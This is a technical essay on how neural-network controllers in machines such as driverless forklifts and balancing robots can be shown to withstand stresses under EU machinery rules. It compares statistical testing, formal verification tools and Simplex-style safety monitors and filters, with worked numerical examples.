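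These are sensible rules, but they set no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. The developer chooses the threshold, and an assessor has to decide whether it is strict enough. One permitted measure, the drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions, can be misleading on its own. A detector that misses one person in 100 in good light and one in 90 in glare loses only about 0.1 percentage points, so it may count as robust even though it is unsafe in both conditions.

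ISO/IEC also notes in the draft that, for closed loops, statistical tests can miss sequences of outputs that lead to a dangerous state, and that the probability of the missed sequences is hard to estimate. It recommends such tests only if the output space is small enough and the developer tests enough sequences. A forklift controller that sets a speed and a steering angle ten times a second produces 200 numbers in ten seconds, so this limitation affects even a simple truck.

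ISO/IEC lists the third part as still under development, with the vote closed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gave 27 April 2026 as the end of the ballot.

The European robustness standard for the AI Act is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, ETUC reported that a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was about to go to the European Commission for review. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed part 2 as a transparency standard and listed no part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows a separate project for part 5, "Robustness", which began on 4 August 2026. Non-binding guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to the old part 2.

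In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A year later, only the quality management standard had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The robustness standard may still be ready before August 2028, when the high-risk rules for AI in products apply. But like the other AI Act standards, it would probably give no presumption of conformity with point (a).

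A general standard may also be too vague to settle how much testing a forklift needs. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness always depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. It criticises the planned AI Act standards for covering all sectors without specifying these, and proposes further layers of standards for particular contexts. For driverless trucks, such a layer could specify lighting levels, pedestrian positions and a maximum rate of missed people. Manufacturers would then no longer set their own pass marks, but the committee writing the standard could also leave out a condition.

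### Can testing alone support certification?

The case for relying on tests is stronger than it might seem from the figure of 342 years. Staging encounters removes the hours in which nothing relevant happens, importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, and earlier experience can justify some initial confidence. A manufacturer can also continue testing after the first sales. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls this "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with a small, closely controlled deployment and expands it as safe operation supports stronger predictions.

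Supporters of testing can also note that nobody measures the failure rate of conventional safety software in this way, and that point (a) does not specify a failure rate. It would be inconsistent to require three million hours of such testing for a neural network and none for a handwritten program.

Engineers can read a handwritten program, trace each requirement to a line of code and, if the program is short, check every branch. They cannot do this with a network's weights, so they have to rely more on tests. Shortcuts that reduce testing also depend on knowledge of the operating conditions. Importance sampling corrects for how often the engineer simulates each disturbance, but not for disturbances missing from the simulator. Staged encounters have the same limitation, and initial confidence in a new network depends on how closely it resembles older products.

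These objections are decisive for the highest levels. Even with staged encounters, level e would take ten times as many as level d, and at three million encounters it is hard to argue that each one adds independent evidence. Operating conditions would also have to stay more constant than most warehouses can guarantee. For levels a and b, a trial with 6 or 60 trucks is feasible, and a manufacturer that limits the sites and freezes the software could reasonably base much of its case on the results.

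Levels c and d lie in between. A manufacturer could run a new pedestrian-detection network on 600 trucks without letting it control them, while a conventional scanner operates the brakes. It could then compare the two and count the people the network missed. A year of this would provide three million hours in real surroundings without exposing anybody to the network's mistakes. This method would test a steering network less well, because the network's commands would never determine where the truck went next. The detection result would apply only to that version of the network, at sites like those in the trial. Somebody would still have to find the people both the network and the scanner missed.

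## Can resilience be proved mathematically?

A proof of resilience shows that a machine never enters a dangerous state from any allowed starting state, under any disturbances within a stated bound. This includes combinations that nobody has tested and the sequences of disturbances an adversary would choose. Engineers can obtain such proofs for small networks that control a machine from a few measured quantities, such as position and speed, but they cannot prove that a camera network will detect every pedestrian.

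### An interval the truck never leaves

In the one-axis example, the forklift's sideways deviation x changes at each step according to x′ = 1.1x + bu + w, and the written rule steers with u = −0.6x. Suppose a neural network replaces the rule, and an engineer has shown that its command never differs from −0.6x by more than 0.2. If e is this difference and the actuator is new (b = 1), then

x′ = 1.1x − 0.6x + e + w = 0.5x + e + w.

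Suppose also that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.3 in either direction. If the truck is within 1.0 of its line, 0.5x is at most 0.5 in size, so the next deviation is at most

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.0.

The truck is therefore still within 1.0 of its line after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the truck never leaves this interval. Mathematicians call such a region an invariant set.

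Now suppose wear can reduce b to any value between 0.6 and 1. The equation becomes

x′ = (1.1 − 0.6b)x + be + w.

The factor in brackets is largest when b = 0.6, which makes it 0.74. The network's error has the most effect when b = 1, where it adds up to 0.2. For an interval of size R to be invariant, it is enough that

0.74R + 0.2 + 0.3 ≤ R,

which gives R ≥ 0.5/0.26, or about 1.92.

The engineer now has to show that the network's error stays within 0.2 at every deviation up to 1.92, not just up to 1.0. The network in the earlier example, whose command levelled off at 0.6, fails this check. Its error passes 0.2 at a deviation of 1.33, and at 1.92 it still gives a command of 0.6 when the rule requires 1.15. This failure reflects a real weakness, the loss of control with a worn actuator described earlier.

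A proof can fail even when the machine is safe. The figure of 1.92 combines two worst cases that cannot occur together, because b cannot be 0.6 in one part of the equation and 1 in another. With b = 0.6 throughout, which is the worst single value, the network's error adds only 0.12, and R falls to 0.42/0.26, or about 1.62. This second calculation proves that the truck will miss a rack 1.8 from the line, which the first could not prove.

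### Bounding a network's output

The proof depends on the error limit of 0.2. Testing the network at a million deviations would not establish this limit, because the error could be larger at deviations between the tested ones. A verification tool instead calculates limits that hold for every input in a region.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two artificial neurons, one calculating max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), and its command is

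u = −0.6 max(0, x) + 0.6 max(0, −x).

This always equals −0.6x, so the true error is zero. The simplest method uses only ranges. For deviations between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the command lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The rule's command has the same range, so this method can only show that the two commands differ by at most 1.2.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain a better method, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. In the example, suitable lines are

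0.5x ≤ max(0, x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

and the same with −x in place of x for the other neuron. Substituting them into the formula for the command gives

−0.6x − 0.3 ≤ u ≤ −0.6x + 0.3.

The error limit falls from 1.2 to 0.3 because the lines preserve the connection between the command and the deviation. Since 0.3 is still above 0.2, the tool splits the region at zero. On each side, one neuron outputs exactly 0 and the other outputs the size of the deviation, so the calculated error is zero and the proof succeeds.

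The tool that Li and colleagues describe, alpha-beta-CROWN, usually begins with a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates linear limits for the whole region, and if these are too loose, it repeatedly splits the region into pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool stops when it has proved the property for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the result is "unknown", which is evidence neither for nor against the controller.

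Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input once produces 16 pieces for four inputs and 4,096 for twelve.

### Following every possible run

Showing where the machine will go takes more than a limit on one command. Reachability analysis calculates a set containing every state the machine could be in after one step, then calculates the next step's set from that one. If none of the sets includes a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the period covered. If the final set also fits inside the starting set, the same reasoning applies again from there, so the proof has no time limit.

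The main difficulty is that overestimates accumulate. Suppose the network copies the rule −0.6x exactly and the truck starts within 1.0 of its line. The true limit on its deviation after one step is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A tool that works out the ranges of the drift and the command separately has to add them:

1.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.0.

This calculation includes the impossible case in which the truck is on the right and the network steers it further right. The second step then starts from 2.0 instead of 0.8 and gives 3.7. After ten steps, or one second, the calculated limit is about 288, while the true limit is about 0.6.

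Modern tools avoid most of this by describing each set with formulas that link the command to the state. They still have to simplify the set at every step because its exact shape soon becomes too complicated to store. Each simplification adds states that the machine cannot reach, and the tool must then track those as well.

### How large a control system can the tools handle?

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems, using the same hardware for all of them. The table shows five of the problems. State variables are the quantities that describe the machine's condition, such as its position and speed.

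| Machine | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Period and control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s, 50 steps | All four tools found a proof, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps | CROWN-Reach took 135 s and CORA 412 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 steps | CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach 3,466 s |
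| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | At most 1,000 | 10 s, 500 steps | CORA took 227 s for a reduced starting region |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 steps | No proof for the full starting region |

The number of state variables doesn't reliably predict how hard a proof will be. The drone has three times as many as the pole on its cart, but the pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so overestimates can grow over 500 steps. CORA succeeded with the pole only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original region. The spacecraft has simple equations of motion, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on distance. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of possible states that CORA calculated grew uncontrollably.

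Whether a proof succeeds also depends on the tool. A third tool, JuliaReach, could not prove the drone's property for the full starting region. It succeeded only when the region was cut to a hundredth of its width in each of the six variables that could vary, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

The tools also disproved some properties. Three of them found that a double pendulum left its permitted range, although the benchmark describes its controller as the "more robust" of two. That label may still be right, because the two controllers had different limits to meet. A manufacturer therefore needs to state exactly what a controller is robust against.

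About six state variables, including deviation, direction, speed and steering angle, could probably describe a driverless forklift's steering. These tools can handle that many if the network is small. But a proof over five seconds would cover only a short part of a shift, unless the set of possible final states fitted inside the set of starting states. The tools' progress is also uneven. Sasaki and colleagues reused the previous year's problems and found that the returning tools solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

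Training a controller to be easier to verify can help more than using a faster verification tool. For the robot avoiding an obstacle, the competition included an ordinary network, trained on single states, and a second one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds on the second.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify networks that keep a small gliding drone on its planned path. Their training methods made the networks more robust, but the limitations of the tools and the complexity of the drone's motion still restricted what they could prove.

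### Certificates without a time limit

Instead of following the machine step by step, an engineer can look for a function that measures how far it is from its target state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step if nothing disturbs the machine. With bounded disturbances, a sufficient condition is

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(present state) + ν,

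where κ is the fraction of V that the controller removes at each step and ν is the most that a disturbance can add. If V starts at or below ν/κ, it stays there.

In the one-axis example, V can be the size of the deviation. The controller removes half of it at each step, and the network's error and the bump together add at most 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, the same as before.

A suitable V is harder to find when there are several state variables. A truck half a metre from its line may be safe if it is pointing back towards the line but not if it is pointing away, so V must depend on both position and direction. Engineers often train a second neural network to calculate V. A verification tool then checks that the inequality holds at every state in the region and that no single step takes the machine outside it. If the tool finds a state where a condition fails, the engineer can add that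 state to the training data and try again.

A barrier function h has the simpler purpose of showing that a machine stays out of danger. It is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones, and the engineer has to show that it can never fall from positive to negative. For a forklift approaching a rack, h could be the distance to the rack minus the braking distance. The proof does not show that the truck returns to its line, but staying out of danger is closer to what point (a) of section 1.2.1 requires. Engineers can also use a barrier function during operation to override a controller.

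Zhouxing Shi (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, included the tool's calculated limits in training so that the network would be easy to verify. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, verification took less than an eleventh as long as with an earlier method, and the region from which the drone was proven to return to its target was 164 times as large.

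An annual competition for verification tools now includes problems based on this method. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that two of the 13 tools solved all 80 of these drone problems, proving the property in 68 cases and finding counterexamples in 12. No other tool solved more than nine. A separate set of problems tested learned safety certificates for machines with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems, half of which had counterexamples.

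These checks cover a whole region of states with no time limit, so they are more useful to a manufacturer than a proof that covers a few seconds. Only two tools succeeded on the drone problems, which is a concern because a manufacturer or notified body would want to confirm an important proof with independent software.

### When the verification tool is wrong

Verification tools are software and can contain errors. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition's main category with 3,164 solved problems but also gave one incorrect answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no such answers, even though its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of it.

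Some of these errors would be harmless in practice, but a wrongly reported proof could lead a manufacturer to sell a dangerous controller. A wrongly reported counterexample wastes the manufacturer's time on a controller that may be safe. One possible remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to write out its proof so that other software can check it. The checking software can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof.

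A less obvious problem is that many tools use exact arithmetic, while the controller's processor rounds every result. In the one-axis example, the interval of 1.0 leaves no room for rounding, because the worst case adds up to exactly 1.0. An interval of 1.01 is safer, since the worst case after one step is then 1.005. The manufacturer also has to verify the version of the network that runs on the truck, because converting 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers after verification creates a different network that the proof doesn't cover.

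### From the model to the real machine

The most serious objection to these proofs is that they cover only a mathematical model of the machine, not the machine the law regulates. If the real truck drifts more than the model predicts, or hits a bump of 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.3, the proof no longer applies.

Small differences between model and machine can change the result. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, three tools proved that a controller would bring a pendulum into its permitted range in time, but a fourth found that the same controller failed. The first three modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, while the fourth modelled it as updating continuously. The drone problems in the other competition are further from reality because a small neural network replaces the drone's equations of motion.

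Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified several networks for steering a small self-driving racing car from laser distance measurements, then ran them on the real car. The car drove safely roughly 90% of the time with all reflective surfaces covered, but crashed more often with them uncovered. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that metal and similar surfaces deflected some of the laser beams, so the sensor reported gaps where there were walls. The proofs had not covered such readings. The researchers could reproduce the crashes in simulation by adding the same faults, but the training methods of the time did not produce a network that coped with them.

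Failing in roughly one run in ten is far too often for a safety function. But the crashes came from a condition missing from the model, so they do not disprove the verified property. A manufacturer that relied on the proof alone would have made the same mistake as one that left glare out of its test plan.

The manufacturer can narrow the gap by measuring how wrong the model is. At every step, the real truck's computer can calculate

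x′ − 1.1x − u,

the difference between the measured deviation and the model's prediction for a new actuator. This residual includes bumps, errors in the equation and sensor noise. If it never exceeds 0.25 in tests on different floors and with different loads, the assumed limit of 0.3 leaves some room. The manufacturer's list of stresses determines which floors and loads those tests should include.

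However, later residuals can exceed the largest one measured in a set of tests. Suppose the truck completes three million steps, about 83 hours at ten steps a second, without a residual above 0.3. The probability of a larger residual is then below one in a million per step, according to the rule used for failure-free test hours. At 36,000 steps an hour, a larger residual could still occur about once every 28 hours.

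The truck therefore needs to keep checking the residual in use and slow down or stop if it exceeds the limit. The invariant set gives it some time to do so after the first assumption fails and before a collision. A bump of 0.4 at the edge of the interval raises the truck's deviation only to 1.1, well short of a rack at 1.8. Judging by its title, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies the same idea to learned certificates.

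On balance, a proof is still useful, though the objection limits what it can establish. It replaces a vague claim that the network is robust with a few assumptions that engineers can measure, such as a limit on bumps and a minimum actuator strength. It also shows how much each assumption matters. But the residual depends on the sensors, so the check can miss some sensor errors. For example, the false position signal that the anomaly detector missed would also barely change this residual.

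### Why cameras are harder

Tools can verify very large image networks, but only for tiny changes to individual pictures. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters. The problems ranged from changing one pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 values in the image. It also solved 66 of 72 problems for a simplified object detector that worked on images of only 52 by 52 pixels, proving that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the object.

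Such a proof covers one photograph and its close variations. A forklift manufacturer needs a result for every image that contains a pedestrian, and no formula defines that set. A proof about ten thousand photographs would not cover a worker crouching in a way that none of them shows.

Physical changes are also hard to express as limits on pixels. Moving a camera slightly changes many pixels in a coordinated way, but the usual method gives each pixel its own range and allows every combination of values. Most of these are images that no camera would record. In one set of 100 cases, the camera moved by about 0.00001 metres or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree. The best tools proved 93 cases and found counterexamples in six. The camera shift that caused a robot arm to fail in Huang and colleagues' tests was two centimetres, about 2,000 times as large.

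Networks trained so that their resilience can be proved also lose accuracy. One such network in Ladner and colleagues' report classified 57.2% of small photographs correctly. For 35.5% of the photographs, the tool proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps. The best adversarial training result mentioned earlier was about 74% accuracy under attacks of the same size. A better attack could lower the 74% figure, but no attack within the 8-step limit can lower the proven 35.5%.

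One way around the large number of pixels is to place a second network, which generates images from a few numbers, in front of the controller. One benchmark does this for an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its direction, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude low sun on a wet surface if the generator never produces that scene. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses the same kind of controller with stochastic world models, which represent uncertainty about what the machine will observe next.

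A manufacturer can also divide the problem. Suppose a camera network estimates the truck's deviation with an error of at most 0.1, and the steering network uses that estimate. Because the steering rule multiplies the estimate by 0.6, the error adds up to 0.06 to the deviation at each step. With a new actuator, the invariant interval grows from 1.0 to

0.56/0.5 = 1.12.

The engineer can prove this part and use tests to support the limit of 0.1. The same division does not work for detecting pedestrians. A small position error moves the truck only slightly, but if the system misses a pedestrian, the controller gets no signal to brake, regardless of what the engineer has proved about steering.

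## Can a conventional safety monitor meet the requirement instead?

A conventional safety monitor can meet the requirement for many machines, because point (a) of section 1.2.1 applies to the control system as a whole. A learned controller may steer badly in low sun or on a wet floor, as long as a simpler monitor limits or stops the machine before anybody is in danger. The manufacturer then has to show that the monitor withstands the stress, which is easier because engineers can check it by ordinary methods and assign it a performance level. The design fails if the monitor cannot detect the hazard, or if the machine cannot reach a safe state in time.

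### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in a 1998 paper cited in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Nesti, Salamini and colleagues write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that it was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. An advanced controller, now often a neural network, normally runs the machine. A switching rule determines whether it or a backup controls the motors. The backup can do much less, but engineers can verify it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

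*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the advanced controller's job. A forklift's backup can brake to a standstill without information about the pallet's destination.

The switching rule depends on what the backup can do, because the advanced controller must never take the machine to a state from which the backup cannot recover it. In the one-axis example, suppose the steering command cannot exceed 0.6 in either direction and bumps never exceed 0.3. If the truck is at a deviation x and the backup steers back as hard as it can, the next deviation is at most

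1.1x − 0.6 + 0.3.

This is no larger than x as long as x is at most 3, so the backup can hold the truck from anywhere within 3 of its line. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the network's command u could take the truck out of this region:

1.1x + u + 0.3 ≤ 3,

with a matching condition on the other side. If the check fails, the backup steers instead. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same test in general terms: the monitor works out what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the backup acted from then on. If the network steers as hard as it can in the wrong direction, the monitor intervenes once the deviation passes 1.9.

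These numbers assume a new actuator. If wear reduces the truck's response b to 0.6, full steering removes only 0.36 per step, and no backup with the same steering limit is certain to recover a truck more than 0.6 from its line. A monitor that still used the limit of 3 would switch to the backup far too late.

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. A network with 769 parameters balanced the pendulum, and a simple proportional controller was the backup. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup should be able to recover it. The backup took over when the index reached 1. To prevent rapid switching between the two, the network regained control only after the index fell to 0.1. The monitor also checked that the network's commands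 arrived on time, which would catch delays caused by an overheated processor. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control and the backup rebalanced the pendulum.

However, the guarantee was not complete, because it requires the monitor to predict the next state, a step Nesti and colleagues left out because the pendulum never jumped out of the recoverable region in their experiments. They also tested the edge of the region with the physical parameters changed by only 5%, and wear or a heavy load can change a machine much more than that.

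### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the learned controller's command instead of replacing the controller. At each step, it chooses the command u that

minimises |u − u₀|, subject to the next state staying in the safe set,

where u₀ is the network's command and the condition must hold for every permitted disturbance. Engineers can define the safe set with a barrier function that they have proved in advance.

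Suppose a rack stands 1.8 from the forklift's line and the engineer sets the safe limit at 1.5. The truck is at 1.2, so its next deviation could be as large as 1.32 + u + 0.3. To keep this within 1.5, u must be −0.12 or lower. The filter therefore leaves a network command of −0.3 unchanged, but changes a command of 0 to −0.12.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this gradual correction with the abrupt switch in Simplex. A filter usually interferes less with the machine's work, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies chattering (rapid changes in the command) as a weakness of filters. The paper also notes that Simplex is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

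A simple limit on the output can also make the learned controller pointless. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, cautions that such limits may restrict a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter. They are also usually unsuitable for a machine with momentum, because its state does not respond immediately to a new command.

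### How early must the monitor act?

For a forklift that stops when a scanner detects somebody ahead, the safe set is a matter of stopping distance. If v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner, computer and brakes, and a the deceleration, the truck needs

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², this is

0.6 + 1.33 ≈ 1.9 m.

A wet floor that halves the deceleration doubles the second term, and the distance rises to about 3.3 m. If the manufacturer has set the scanner to trigger a stop at 2 m, the scanner still detects the person at that distance and the brakes still close on time, but the truck hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The monitor fails under this stress, even though every component works to its specification, because the 2 m setting assumes a deceleration that the truck cannot reach on a wet floor.

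Stresses can also combine. The table adds the 3% slope that the forklift's instructions permit, with the truck travelling downhill.

| Floor | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 1.5 m/s² | 1.9 m |
| Dry, 3% downhill | 1.2 m/s² | 2.3 m |
| Wet, level | 0.75 m/s² | 3.3 m |
| Wet, 3% downhill | 0.46 m/s² | 5.0 m |

All these distances are for a person standing still. A person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.6 m while it stops on the dry, level floor and 4.7 m on the wet one.

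The manufacturer could set the scanner for the worst case, but a truck that stops for anybody within five metres would hardly move in a busy aisle. The manufacturer could instead lower the truck's speed, since at 1.5 m/s it can stop within 2 m on the wet, level floor. The truck could also measure its deceleration whenever it brakes and slow down if the deceleration is too low. This helps with brake wear, which is gradual, but does not reveal a puddle the truck has not yet reached.

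Nesti and colleagues faced this problem with a small wheeled rover on a slippery corridor floor. They set the distances for three zones around the rover by experiment. In the two outer zones, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until an operator confirmed it could continue. They then sent the rover towards an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the monitor prevented a collision. The test supports those distances on that floor, but a wetter floor would need new measurements.

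### What monitors prevent and what they cost

The rover's monitor also triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The zones slowed the rover, and it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop.

The corridor was only about two metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to avoid many false alarms, which would have stopped the rover needlessly. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but their simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not hit a wall, but a manufacturer could not use the speed limit to justify small zones in a monitor that has to withstand tampering.

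Other experiments give success rates, as percentages, with and without a filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports 13.3 hours of tests in which a real robot hand turned objects to 4,800 target positions, with a filter meant to prevent drops. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues tested simulated arms near a moving object.

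| Experiment | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* | Runs with a collision | 65.6 | 27.3 |
| | Tasks completed | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| | Tasks completed without a collision | 29.4 | 50.4 |
| *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching* | Targets reached, coarse tolerance | 95.2 | 91.5 |
| | Targets reached, precise tolerance | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Römer and colleagues | Tasks completed | 70 | 69 to 72 |

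In these tests the filters reduced performance only slightly, except when the hand had to be precise. But a filter that still allows collisions in more than a quarter of runs is nowhere near good enough for a safety function. Part of the reason is that a filter protects only what its model includes. *VLPSA* (2026) reports some collisions even with a filter that covers the robot's whole body and all its surroundings, though in theory such a filter should prevent them all. The filter lost much of its benefit when the model left out the object in the robot's grip. A forklift has the same problem with a pallet that sticks out beyond its forks.

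A filter can also push a learned controller into situations that its training didn't cover. Römer and colleagues compared their method with a filter based on barrier functions, which moves the arm out of the way of the object. With that filter, the arm completed only 4% of the tasks. Their own method keeps the arm on its planned path and changes only its speed. At every step, the program checks whether the next short movement, followed by a complete stop, is safe. The arm makes the movement if the check passes and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed. A safe stop is therefore always available, provided that the object moves no faster than the program assumes and the errors in its measured position stay within their limits.

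This safety check hardly affected the success rate, but the method as a whole lowered it. An ordinary controller with no safety check completed 91% of the tasks, compared with 70% for the new method with its check switched off. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the way the method plans movements. A filter that only brakes also cannot steer around a stationary obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to train the controller on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different paths, so that detours resemble its training data.

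A forklift steered by a network has an advantage here, because braking on its planned path is usually enough. After a stop, the network receives images from a place the forklift was going to pass anyway.

### When the monitor shares a sensor or a computer

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the learned controller can fail when the controller does. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network and the monitor both used distances from one laser scanner. The researchers kept the camera out of the safety channel because lighting affects images and a laser measures distance directly. This protects the monitor against glare, but not against false distances from the scanner. A shared sensor is acceptable only if something independent detects its faults, such as a self-test that stops the truck when dirt covers the scanner's window.

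Because copies of a network make the same errors, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Some recent filters instead rely on the learned controller they are meant to check. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the filter uses the controller's attention, a measure of which parts of the image most influence it, to identify the object the robot is reaching for. The filter then removes that object from its list of obstacles. If the controller mistook a worker's hand for the target, the filter would stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

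The rover's network and monitor ran on one chip, and a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, kept them apart. This saves space and power and stops a software fault or an intruder in the network's virtual machine from reaching the monitor, but it does not protect the monitor if the whole chip overheats or loses power. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* explains that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the advanced controller, so the system stays safe only if the backup and the switching rule run correctly in every cycle. For a forklift, a separate safety controller with brakes that close when power fails is usually more convincing.

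### People whom only a learned detector can recognise

In an open aisle, a laser scanner can stop the truck for any object without recognising it. At a rack, the truck has to push its forks into a pallet, and stopping for every object would prevent this. If the manufacturer shrinks the scanner's field there, the scanner may no longer detect somebody crouching beside the pallet.

A camera network might recognise that person, but a conventional safety program probably could not. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) note in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* that conventional controllers may be unable to process image data reliably. If so, the monitor cannot check the network's answer by a simpler method.

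The manufacturer can often change the task so that the machine doesn't have to recognise people. At 0.3 m/s, the forklift stops within 12 centimetres on a dry floor and 15 on a wet one, so a soft bumper with a pressure switch could stop it before it pressed hard against anyone. The last two metres to the pallet would take almost seven seconds instead of one. Römer and colleagues use a similar principle for tasks that involve contact, such as a robot taking a block from somebody's hand. Their program keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the thresholds for pain and injury.

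This does not work if the machine has to move fast near people and treat them differently from objects. Researchers have therefore begun to train the filter as well. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a filter that uses only camera images helps a robot avoid a moving person. The filter in the robot-hand experiment was learned too. Such filters may prevent many accidents, but each is a second learned controller, and the manufacturer needs the same kind of evidence for it as for the first.

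### Machines that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power stops a forklift, but it makes a walking robot collapse. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It would also have little time to do anything before it fell. A robot modelled as a weight on a rigid leg 0.9 metres long, leaning by 2° when its motors go slack, would lean by about 40° roughly 1.1 seconds later.

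The backup for such a robot therefore has to keep it balanced at least until it has knelt or sat down. Throughout, the backup needs power, working motors and a reliable measurement of the robot's tilt. Under the rule, the robot cannot withstand a stress simply by shutting down, and part of its control system has to keep working correctly. The pendulum experiment shows that a simple backup can keep a machine with two moving parts balanced. A humanoid has many joints and may be standing on an uneven floor, so it is much harder to calculate which states a simple backup can recover it from.

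The manufacturer can reduce the danger in other ways, such as keeping people far enough away that the robot cannot fall on them, but this is not possible if the robot hands objects to people.

Standards for these machines are at an early stage. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The industrial robot standard does not address the risks of mobility, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial sites. According to ISO, a planned standard for other industrial mobile robots also excludes actively balancing robots.

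ISO's dedicated standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is at the committee draft stage. It covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means, need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover integrating the robots into a site. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. DIN lists a matching European project that started in January 2026. Until it is finished, a manufacturer in the European Union has to justify its own solution for a robot that loses power.

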